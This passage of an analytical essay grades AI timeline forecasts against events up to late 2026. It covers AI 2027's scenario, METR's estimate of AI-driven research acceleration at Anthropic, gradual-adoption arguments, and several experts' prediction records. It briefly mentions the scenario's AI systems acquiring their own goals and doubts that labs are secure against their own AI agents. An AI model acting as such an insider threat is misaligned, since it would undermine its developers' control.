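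The Forecasting Research Institute wants to identify LEAP's most accurate panellists and see what they believe about other subjects. On the Millennium question, the experts who gave more than 81% will have log scores below 0.21, and those who gave less than 30% will have scores above 1.20. The institute could compare how the two groups rated AI's likely impact in 2025, then repeat the comparison on questions about work, drugs and electricity, where fast progress in mathematics would not automatically favour either group.

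## Scenarios of rapid transformation graded against events

Most survey questions concern one event or quantity, but *AI 2027* connects many events in a single story. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional AI company, from mid-2025, when unreliable AI assistants go on sale, to the end of 2027. That year, AI systems take over the company's coding and then its research, and improve until they reach superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task.

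### One path out of many

Kokotajlo and colleagues aimed for predictive accuracy and made the scenario as concrete as they could so that people could check it later, but they also call it one of many possible futures. In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), co-author Eli Lifland recalls that the team gave perhaps a 10 or 20% chance to the goals that the AI systems develop in the story, because an AI's exact goals are so hard to predict. Any equally specific story would include similarly unlikely details, so counting wrong details is a poor way to grade the scenario.

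The year in the title causes more confusion. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI an 8% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028 and 11% in 2029, and spreads the rest over later years. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2029. If 2027 passes without AGI, her log score on whether it would arrive that year is 0.20, a very small penalty.

Scott Alexander's announcement of the scenario, *Introducing AI 2027*, suggests treating it as roughly the 80th percentile for speed, meaning there was about an 80% chance that events would move more slowly. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing, and Alexander's was later. Alexander therefore expected a pace ratio (actual speed divided by the scenario's speed) below 1, so a grade of 65% doesn't refute his forecast.

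### Grades in February and August 2026

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that measurable progress during 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. This figure is an average, and the pace varied widely between categories.

| Category | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (real software issues) | 85% by mid-2025, from 72% | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
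| AI's speed-up of software research | Rising during 2025 | At the end of 2025, about where the scenario began |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace, with doubts about the largest training run |
| Leading company's advantage over American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13, a pace ratio of 0.19. AI's speed-up of research progressed at about 17% of the predicted pace, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping researchers at the start. The length of coding tasks AI could complete grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the timeline model, but at only 0.66 times the pace on the group's published graph, which contained an error.

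The written predictions were more accurate. As predicted, AI agents appeared on schedule but had trouble attracting wide use, while specialised coding agents spread quickly. Some of the predictions were easy to get right. For example, the description of how companies train a model to follow a written specification was already true when the scenario came out.

If progress had continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, full coding automation would have arrived in late 2027 and superintelligence in mid-2029. The group expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so it moved those dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

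In August the group graded the scenario again and put the pace at 70 to 90%, depending on which measures it included and how it averaged them. It had dropped older predictions, including those for mid-2025 test scores, one of which had fallen short, so part of the rise may come from the change in which predictions were graded. But dropping the late-2025 predictions about computing power, which were mostly on pace, would have lowered the average.

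The scenario's account of early 2026, headed "Coding Automation", held up well, but its account of mid-2026 did not. In the story, the Chinese government combines China's AI projects and makes computing power a priority, but the group found no sign of this. OpenBrain is also secure against insiders and the best criminal hackers in the story, whereas the group doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI was secure even against its own AI agents.

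The team said its biggest error was in predicting public salience, or how much attention the public pays to AI. The survey measure it had chosen showed no increase, but the team thought AI had become more prominent anyway and wondered whether it had picked the wrong measure. A reader objected that the team's impression came from hearing mostly from people who already care about AI. Kokotajlo agreed that outsiders with no other evidence should trust the survey over the team's impressions, but he also thought the category might not belong in an estimate of technical pace. Leaving it out would have made the scenario look more accurate.

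The argument about salience shows why self-grading matters. The same people wrote the predictions, chose and weighted the measures, and judged the results. They reported embarrassing errors and published their data, so outsiders can recalculate the averages. Still, forecasters and other graders can differ widely. Ray Kurzweil put his own accuracy at 86%, while the volunteers put it at less than half.

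### The curve behind the date

Before the February grades, titotal had published a long critique of the timeline model behind *AI 2027*. Much of it concerned a curve for the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. In one version of the model, each doubling of that length takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes $d$ months, then infinitely many doublings take

$$d + 0.9d + 0.81d + \dots = \frac{d}{1-0.9} = 10d$$

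With a first doubling of five months, AI could complete tasks of any length after 50 months. AI's present ability then hardly affects the forecast date. Starting from 15-minute tasks, AI would reach tasks of ten working years in about 41 months. Starting from one-second tasks, it would take about 47 months. A 900-fold error in the starting point would move the date by only six months, compared with about four years if the doubling time stayed at five months.

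That is a serious weakness, because the date comes mostly from the assumption that doublings speed up, and no one can tell such a curve from an ordinary exponential using a short run of past data. Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and made changes. The group later replaced the model and began using other measures alongside task length, such as company revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers. The date could still be right even though the model was flawed. Lifland had never fully trusted the model, and his own forecast for a superhuman coder was 2030, while the model's was December 2028.

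### Later, then earlier, then much earlier

Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2027 from 2022 until January 2025. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025 and to the end of 2029 by August. Anyone following his team that year could reasonably have concluded that it was backing away from its forecast of rapid progress.

In April 2026 the revisions changed direction, and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought forward two forecasts for the arrival of the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Progress on coding tasks had been faster than they expected, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months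 after its release.

Kokotajlo shifted his dates partly because, after seeing an impressive new model, he decided that an automated coder would need to handle tasks one year long instead of three. This change of judgement removes 1.6 doublings. At his estimate of four months per doubling, that accounts for about six months of a total shift of around a year and a half. The August update moved the dates only slightly earlier. Kokotajlo was struck that three methods of extrapolation gave nearly the same answer, and he became somewhat more confident.

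Less than three months later, the group changed its forecasts again. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human team without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. The forecasters also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

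These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. This assumption makes them harder to score because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down. If companies do slow down and 2027 passes without a superhuman researcher, the forecast will be neither right nor wrong.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The biggest reason for the November shift was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which mainly assesses how much AI has sped up the company's own progress in research and development (R&D). METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff.

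METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is an index that combines many test scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but could not explain why it had lasted so long. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then builds even better AI.) METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Staff said that AI mainly assisted researchers and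 seldom made important contributions on its own.

The estimate could be too high. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two of METR's caveats: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If that growth was 20% below normal, for instance, a ratio of 1.9 would be only about 1.5 relative to a normal period. METR also gave little weight to informal polls of employees, who estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster, because people answered with little thought and one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. The estimate could also be too low for future periods if automating more of the research speeds it up further.

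### How the estimate got ahead of the scenario

Lifland and colleagues translated METR's findings into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone. This is about what one gets by taking the index's 1.9 and giving AI credit for 80% of the extra speed:

$$1 + 0.8 \times 0.9 \approx 1.7$$

*AI 2027* reaches that pace of overall progress about five months later, so reality was ahead of the scenario on this measure. The scenario also has AI nearly doubling the speed of software research by the end of 2026, but AI speeds up overall progress by less, because that also depends on computing power.

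In August, even the group's most aggressive model, built with Kokotajlo's estimates, gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7 in November 2026. If METR's estimate is right, that forecast gets a log score of at least 3.2, and the forecasters best known for expecting rapid transformation underestimated the speed-up. In February, AI's speed-up of research was the category where the scenario was furthest ahead of events.

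METR's estimate is so uncertain that the group's model may have been badly wrong or only somewhat wrong. At the low end of METR's range, an overall pace of 1.3 with the same 80% share gives an AI speed-up of only 1.24, while a pace of 3 at the high end gives 2.6.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn the new estimate into a date for the superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
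| Extrapolate AI's "research taste", or judgement about which ideas to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolate how much faster staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
| Extrapolate the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolate the research speed-up gained per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the group's model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

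The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods depend heavily on about a year of data from one company, Anthropic. If its recent progress was a temporary burst, most of the methods will fail together. Three methods also agreed in August, and the group was still greatly surprised in November.

### How much outsiders can check

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its conclusions depended on the missing material, but readers must otherwise trust METR's judgement. Researchers at both organisations were also unsure how to interpret much of what they saw.

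Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of the conclusions, though he thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was helping.

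Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and rapid progress could attract investors. METR, however, doesn't accept payment for its work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It also found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

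Cotra (2026), who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, interprets the public evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The threshold requires progress at twice the fastest earlier sustained rate, plausibly because of AI. Her naive extrapolation, which assumes the acceleration compounds, gives superintelligence within a year.

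The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the report should have surprised fewer people. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he argues that the companies had been describing this acceleration for months. He notes that someone looking only at released models could still see a steady trend with one sudden jump, but that the unreleased models rule this out. Outsiders can't test those models, so they have to take the strongest public evidence for an acceleration on trust.

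In a later post on the reactions, Zvi warned that some people were overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year below 50%, though not far below, which is still a very fast forecast. His objection to people's confidence is fair, because some had moved their dates by years after a single report with a wide margin of error.

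Ramez Naam, a technology writer, doubts that tests like these measure the right thing. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the scenario with data on how OpenAI's staff use AI in their work. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* projected. Real work is messier than benchmark tasks, and Naam thinks the gap between the two is widening. So in November 2026 reality was five months ahead of the scenario on one measure and well behind it on another. Naam's data come from a different company, and both measures could be accurate if AI speeds up research mainly by doing its well-specified parts.

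### What 2026 Looks Like

Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. He and his *AI 2027* colleagues say the earlier scenario got many things wrong but was surprisingly successful overall. They credit it with predicting $100 million training runs, broad controls on AI chip exports, and the rise of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in steps. They cite a separate evaluation on LessWrong as evidence that it has held up well.

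Whether the 2021 scenario deserves credit for predicting chain-of-thought depends partly on interpretation. It described "bureaucracies" in which programmers link many calls to a model so that it can handle harder problems. A generous grader would say this describes today's reasoning models and agents, while a strict one would point out that companies now train the reasoning into the model itself.

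The scenario underestimated some AI developments and overestimated others. Kokotajlo expected AI to match human experts at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero ranked in the top 10% of players in an online league in 2022. He also expected AI propaganda to become a powerful force in politics, but a member of the *AI 2027* team has since acknowledged that it has been less effective than feared.

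Kokotajlo considers *AI 2027* more speculative than his 2021 scenario, which mostly extended existing trends. *AI 2027* does the same for about two years and then describes a runaway acceleration with no close precedent. His success with the 2021 scenario is good evidence for the early part of *AI 2027*, which has also been fairly accurate, but much weaker evidence for its account of what happens once AI takes over research.

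### Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He reasoned that more computing power and better algorithms would produce another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

His clearest success was projecting that AI investment would reach about $500 billion in 2026, at a time when many readers found such figures absurd. Early in 2026, the largest American technology companies announced plans to spend more than $600 billion that year, mostly on data centres and equipment for AI. The two totals don't cover exactly the same spending, but his projection was about the right size.

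He was wrong about open models, which anyone can download and run. He expected them to struggle because leading companies would stop publishing their best methods. The companies did become more secretive, but Chinese developers release many of their strongest models openly. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the best Chinese models only about four months behind the American leaders on a combined index of test scores. The group thought the index might understate the gap, but even an eight-month gap would hardly show that open models were struggling.

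Other predictions are harder to grade. Aschenbrenner wrote that AI would outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026. On examinations and short assignments, it did so well before then, but a grader who requires AI to do a graduate's whole job would mark the prediction wrong. He gave no probability for AGI by 2027, so even if the outcome is clear, people could still argue about how right or wrong he was.

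The verdict on his argument from computing power also depended on when it was graded. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project guessed that no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5 a year earlier. A grader could then have said that his trend was failing. By November, METR was reporting faster progress without faster growth in computing power, which supports his expectation of a large jump but only part of his explanation for it.

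### A model that put transformation too late

Cotra's 2020 model, known as biological anchors, is a useful counterexample to the idea that people who expect transformation always expect it too soon. Its name comes from the biological quantities that Cotra used to estimate how much computation training transformative AI would take, such as the computation a human brain performs during childhood or that evolution performed in producing brains. What a company can afford depends on three things:

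$$\text{effective computation} = \text{spending} \times \text{computation per dollar} \times \text{algorithmic efficiency}$$

The forecast date is the year when the left side reaches the amount required. The model's median was 2050, and in 2022 Cotra moved her own median to about 2040. Transformative AI had not arrived by late 2026, so nobody can score the date yet, but progress so far has been much faster than the model implied.

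A 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten attributes most of the error in Cotra's forecast to the rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given level of performance every two to three years. Researchers at Epoch AI later estimated that for language models it had halved about every eight months. Over five years, halving every two and a half years reduces the computation needed fourfold, while halving every eight months reduces it about 180-fold.

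A hundredfold gain from algorithms would take nearly 17 years at Cotra's rate and less than four and a half at Epoch AI's. The idea that more computation would produce much more capable AI held up well, but changing this one growth rate moved the forecast date by many years. Someone could therefore accept the transformative framing, reason carefully within it and still predict a date decades too late.

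### Have the AI people been right a lot?

The journalist Dylan Matthews argues that "the AI people have been right a lot", which is fair for the broad direction of events. Kokotajlo expected expensive training runs and chip controls when few people outside the field were thinking about either, Aschenbrenner was right about investment, and Cotra correctly bet on computing power. The sceptical forecast that progress would soon stall did badly over the same years.

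The claim has been much less accurate on dates, especially those given by company leaders. In July 2020 Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. In April 2024 he said that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive in 2025. Neither prediction came true by its date. When an interviewer asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in late 2024 what he was excited about in 2025, he answered "AGI". His answer may have been partly a joke, and it is weaker evidence than Musk's explicit dates.

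Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, made a more careful forecast in 2011, giving human-level AI a most likely year of 2025 and a mean of 2028. His distribution put a large share of the probability after 2025, so the 2025 figure alone is not enough to call the forecast a failure. It now looks far better than most forecasts from 2011, although it could still prove too early.

In March 2025, Amodei said that AI might be writing 90% of code within three to six months, a prediction that was precise about timing but vague about scope. By September it was clearly false for programmers in general, though it may have been close to true for some teams at AI companies. His better-known statement, that "powerful AI" could come as early as 2026, gives only the earliest plausible date, so it wouldn't be proven wrong if powerful AI didn't arrive that year.

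Company leaders have inside information, but they also raise money by promising rapid progress. When *AI 2027* came out, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, or by about 2030. Their forecasts deserve some weight after METR's findings, but Musk's record shows why insiders who give a confident date need to give a probability too.

Matthews's phrase also groups people who made very different forecasts. Cotra's model was too slow, Musk was too fast, and Kokotajlo's August model was too slow about an acceleration that his scenario had placed only a few months later. Almost any group would look good if it were judged on each question by whichever member was right.

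These forecasters most often misjudged how people and governments would react. The public paid less attention than *AI 2027* predicted, China had not combined its AI projects, and propaganda had less effect than Kokotajlo feared. These cases are few, and the people grading the forecasts chose which ones to discuss. But they fit the simple explanation that test scores, spending and computing power follow trends a forecaster can extend, while political reactions mostly don't.

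### The month of grading

Judgments of *AI 2027* depended heavily on when they were made. In November 2025 its authors were moving their dates later, and a critic could say that they had been carried away by a good story. In February 2026 their own grades supported a milder version of that criticism. Nine months later they were forecasting a superhuman AI researcher for 2027, close to the scenario's original timing, and their most surprising error was expecting too little acceleration.

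The critics of 2025 and the alarmed readers of November 2026 both reacted before there was a final result. A forecaster can reduce this problem by publishing probabilities for several fixed dates and naming the measures in advance, so that nobody can pick the month that best supports their view. For the November forecasts, the next such date is the end of 2027. If companies don't slow down and no superhuman researcher has appeared by then, the people who moved their dates earlier will have made the larger mistake.

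## Forecasts of gradual change checked against adoption and work

Narayanan and Kapoor don't give a dated scenario that can be checked, but they describe how a technology moves from the laboratory into the economy. If they are right, AI test scores can rise quickly while employment and output change slowly. There are now about twenty months of evidence on both.

### Speed limits at every stage

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages: inventing a method, turning it into a product (which they call innovation), adopting the product, and adapting to it. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan pairs these stages with ways of measuring them.

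| Stage | Measure | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas, and some knowledge requires slow experiments on people |
| Innovation | Experiments comparing people with and without the product | Products have to learn from mistakes in real workplaces |
| Early adoption | Surveys | Habits, training and safety rules |
| Adaptation | Economic statistics | Firms have to reorganise, and governments have to rewrite laws |

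Slow adoption can also hold back innovation. Narayanan argues that AI can't learn much more from the internet and now has to learn by doing, often in places where mistakes can have serious consequences. A program can learn chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because safety limited how much developers could expand each round of road testing.

The essay predicts that adoption will stay slow wherever errors are dangerous. One of its examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, which looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

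### What would change Narayanan's mind

Few events could refute the causal claim at the core of the thesis, but Narayanan has been more specific in conversation. In April 2025 Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, discussed what would count against his view. He said that any of these would shift it substantially:

- a general-purpose assistant, by 2025 or 2026, that could send emails and book flights well enough for people to want to use it
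- an agent reliable enough to do the shopping or plan a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell
- an AI system that learned a practical skill, such as driving or interviewing a client and drafting a legal complaint, mostly in the laboratory
- AI companies letting their own systems lead teams, handle purchasing and move large sums of money.

He prefers to judge whole worldviews against many indicators, because questions precise enough for a forecasting site tend to be very narrow. This is reasonable but leaves more room for argument about the result. In August 2026 Cotra judged that AI was still far from being able to organise a wedding, and Anthropic's staff later told METR that AI mainly assisted them. These checks have not contradicted his view so far, although the test of the assistant depends on how many mistakes a user will tolerate.

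Narayanan (July 2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as AI that improves itself. He added that even then, no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

### The reply from the *AI 2027* camp

In its 2025 reply, the AI Futures Project expects AI to start improving itself within 2 to 10 years, and thinks the resulting systems could overcome most of these limits. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious adopters, when the most aggressive ones will determine the pace. A doctor can start using ChatGPT immediately, even though a hospital may take years to approve a sepsis tool. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

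The adopters that matter most in *AI 2027* are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and already know how to use their own products. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from copying short snippets out of a chatbot to using agents that write entire files.

The group also doubts that learning from experience has to be slow. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so two decades of work on self-driving cars may show only that those systems needed far more data than people do. If future AI learns from fewer examples, the delay would be shorter.

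Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the remaining bottlenecks lie outside the AI system, so better technical design can't remove them. In a passage quoted by Asterisk, they accept that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves self-improvement. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed is evidence that the limits on invention are looser than they thought. It is much weaker evidence about the later stages, because faster progress at an AI company doesn't shorten drug trials or change payment rules.

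The two camps also measure adoption differently. About 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. The AI Futures Project objects that hours are a poor guide to importance, since Amazon is important even though most people spend only a few minutes a week on it. Both measures are useful, but the share of people who have used AI can approach 100% long before most work changes.

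### Radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent modern neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most.

The number of active radiologists in the United States has since grown by about 10%, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, and there were 7,469 open positions in May 2026. American regulators had cleared more than 700 radiology models by the time Works in Progress published *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, yet training programmes offered a record 1,208 positions in 2025.

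Several of the causes fit the stages above. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Nobody has settled who is liable when AI misses a tumour. Radiologists also advise other doctors and carry out procedures, so faster reading gives them more time for that work. Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists. Reality is far more complicated* (2026) adds that the new tools need so much checking that they aren't yet easing workloads.

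But the population is ageing, and older people need more scans, so employment could have grown even if AI had made each radiologist somewhat more productive. These figures therefore show that Hinton's advice was bad, but not that AI had no effect. In 2025 Hinton said he had been speaking only about image analysis. That makes his forecast of what AI would be able to do more defensible, but a medical student who took his advice in 2016 would still have passed up a field that was short of workers for the next decade.

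### 47% of American jobs

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013) estimated how susceptible American jobs were to automation, though it is often cited as a failed forecast that 47% of them would disappear. Frey, Osborne and a group of machine-learning specialists labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not, and a statistical model extended those labels to 702 occupations. The 47% is the share of employment in occupations to which the model gave a probability of automation above 70%.

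They wrote that such jobs might be automatable within "perhaps a decade or two", and said they weren't trying to predict how many would actually be automated. American employment grew by about 20 million over the next ten years. That growth is strong evidence against the job losses some readers took the estimate to forecast, but it hardly tests the estimate itself, which was about what machines could do.

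The method may still have exaggerated how susceptible jobs were to automation. Economists at the OECD later looked at the tasks within each job instead of labelling whole occupations, and put 9% of American jobs at high risk. A job can contain many automatable tasks and still need a person for the rest, as happened in radiology.

### The year of the agent

At the start of 2025, Sam Altman wrote that the first AI agents may "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Newport, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, reports that this didn't happen outside programming. In one case, ChatGPT Agent spent fourteen minutes trying to choose an option from a drop-down menu. The result doesn't refute Altman, who had only said "may", but other executives hedged less. Marc Benioff of Salesforce said agents would soon bring a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions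 of dollars.

The August 2026 Business Standard column *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed* cites a global survey by the accounting firm PwC in which 14% of workers used generative AI daily and 6% used agents. PwC published the survey in 2025, so it describes the year of Altman's forecast better than late 2026.

Newport concluded that nobody knew how to build the promised digital employees. Gary Marcus told him that the language models behind these agents would never deliver on the promises. The failure of agents in 2025 is good evidence that the optimists had the date wrong, but the next year's results show why it was weak evidence that language models would never deliver.

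### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, in fields such as design, architecture and data analysis. Graders judge whether a reasonable client would find the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%.

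Anyone who took the 2.5% to mean that agents were decades away from professional work was badly wrong. The index also avoids the common complaint that benchmark tasks are unrealistic, because people had paid for this work. But its projects come with a full brief, and it excludes work that needs a team or repeated discussion with the client. A score of 41.3% therefore doesn't mean that AI can replace 41.3% of freelancers. More than half of the projects still fall short, so clients would also need an easy way to find the failures.

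AI also progressed faster in mathematics than either camp expected. In their joint essay of November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the *AI 2027* forecasters all expected that in early 2029 AI would not be able to discover new science independently. Ten months later, OpenAI's agents produced the Navier–Stokes proof. Humans had chosen the problem, and one could argue that mathematics isn't science, but a forecaster who had expected this result probably would not have agreed to the essay's prediction.

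Marcus has a more precise bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, on whether AI will manage at least eight of ten hard tasks by the end of 2027. One task is to convert proofs written in ordinary mathematical language into a form a computer can check, with little or no human involvement. In September 2026 Anthropic published a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents wrote in 11 days under one researcher. That comes very close to completing the task, but Marcus still wins if AI fails any three of the ten, and the others include writing prize-worthy books and making a Nobel-level discovery.

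### Why software engineers still have jobs

Programming is the best test of whether adoption still lags once AI is highly capable, because AI is most capable at it and programmers adopted AI early. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan told Mounk that AI already writes most code, yet the number of employed software engineers is still growing, perhaps a little more slowly than before.

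He divides the work into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering it, which includes testing, maintenance and taking responsibility. If each takes a third of an engineer's time and AI makes writing ten times faster, the whole job speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{\frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{3}\times\frac{1}{10}} \approx 1.43$$

Even if code could be written instantly, this would rise only to 1.5. Customers may also want more software if it becomes cheaper, which would keep engineers employed.

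The calculation assumes that AI does not speed up the other two-thirds. Mounk objects that future agents might help to choose problems and test code, and that new companies could organise themselves around AI from the start. If AI made all three parts ten times faster, the whole job would be ten times faster. Narayanan has been right about employment so far, but his explanation predicts continued employment only while people still make the decisions and are held accountable.

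### Sixteen out of seventeen

Marcus counts 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. He predicted, among other things, that AGI wouldn't arrive, that hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) would persist, that agents would be unreliable and that few AI companies would make a profit. Elon Musk and others had publicly predicted that AGI would arrive by the end of 2025, so Marcus deserves some credit for being right.

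The tally is a poor measure of skill, however. He graded himself and attached no probabilities, and many of the predictions were that something wouldn't happen. If "high confidence" means 90%, he should expect about 15.3 correct answers and would get 16 or more nearly half the time, so the count is consistent with good calibration. But anyone who assumed 2025 would bring no dramatic breaks would have given most of the same answers.

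The list also left out much of what changed in 2025. AI became much better at simple computer tasks, and the leading companies' revenue grew far faster than forecasters expected. A forecast like "Agents won't be reliable" can stay true even when agents improve a lot.

His list for 2026 has six or seven predictions, depending on how one counts, and has held up less neatly:

| Prediction | Position in early December 2026 |
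|---|---|
| No AGI in 2026 or 2027 | Holding for 2026, open for 2027 |
| Humanoid home robots are mostly demonstrations | Probably right |
| Work on world models and neurosymbolic AI increases | Too vague to fail |
| 2025 becomes known as the peak of the bubble | Doubtful, since investment kept growing |
| A backlash grows and AI becomes an issue in the midterm elections | Probably right |
| His predictions will be less accurate than last year's | Plausible |

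Marcus wrote that few people would still publicly disagree with him about AGI. By November the *AI 2027* forecasters were predicting a superhuman AI researcher for 2027, so he misjudged how long that agreement would last. "Neurosymbolic" AI combines neural networks with explicit rules, and a generous grader could count language models that work with proof checkers as an example.

The bubble prediction is hard to grade because he allowed that valuations might rise before they fell. Big technology companies planned to spend far more in 2026 than they had in 2025. In November the Bank of England called some share prices "stretched" despite recent falls, so a crash could still come, though from a later peak.

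### Forecasts with probabilities attached

Understanding AI's *17 predictions for AI in 2026* (2025) is a better test because each prediction has a probability. The contributors expected AI to keep improving rapidly while its economic effects stayed modest, which combines a fast view of capability with a gradual view of adoption.

| Prediction for 2026 | Probability | Position in early December |
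|---|---|---|
| Five big technology companies spend over $500 billion on capital projects | 75% | Almost certainly right |
| OpenAI and Anthropic both reach their revenue goals | 80% | Very likely right |
| AI completes software tasks that take a person 20 hours, half the time | 55% | Very likely right |
| AI causes no major catastrophe | 90% | Right so far |

The revenue goals were $30 billion for OpenAI and $15 billion for Anthropic. OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion in the third quarter and had annualised revenue of about $50 billion at the end of November. It was taking in about $5 billion a quarter at the start of the year, so its 2026 revenue should be at least $32 billion. Anthropic's annualised revenue was already $14 billion in February.

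Checking the task-length forecast takes a little inference. In May, METR estimated that the best model could complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time. The task length at which a model succeeds half the time is usually at least five times longer, so for that model it was probably 15 hours or more. Stronger models have come out since.

If all four predictions come true, their average Brier score will be 0.08 and their average log score 0.30, much better than answering 50% to everything. That result would show that someone can expect gradual economic change and still forecast rapid growth in spending, revenue and ability. It wouldn't show that these forecasters were underconfident, because perfectly calibrated forecasters would get all four right about 30% of the time if the questions were independent.

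Timothy B. Lee, who runs the site, also gave a 90% chance that American GDP in the third quarter of 2026 would be no more than 3.5% higher than a year earlier. He reasoned that if a takeoff was due in 2027, growth should already be unusually high by late 2026. That doesn't quite follow, because in *AI 2027* most of the acceleration happens inside one company first, and GDP rises sharply only at the end of 2027. Both camps should have expected ordinary growth in 2026, so a correct forecast would do little to show which is right.

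### Small productivity forecasts

The economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known gradual forecast of AI's economic effect in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour and capital, by about 0.7% over ten years. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI would affect by the average cost saving on each:

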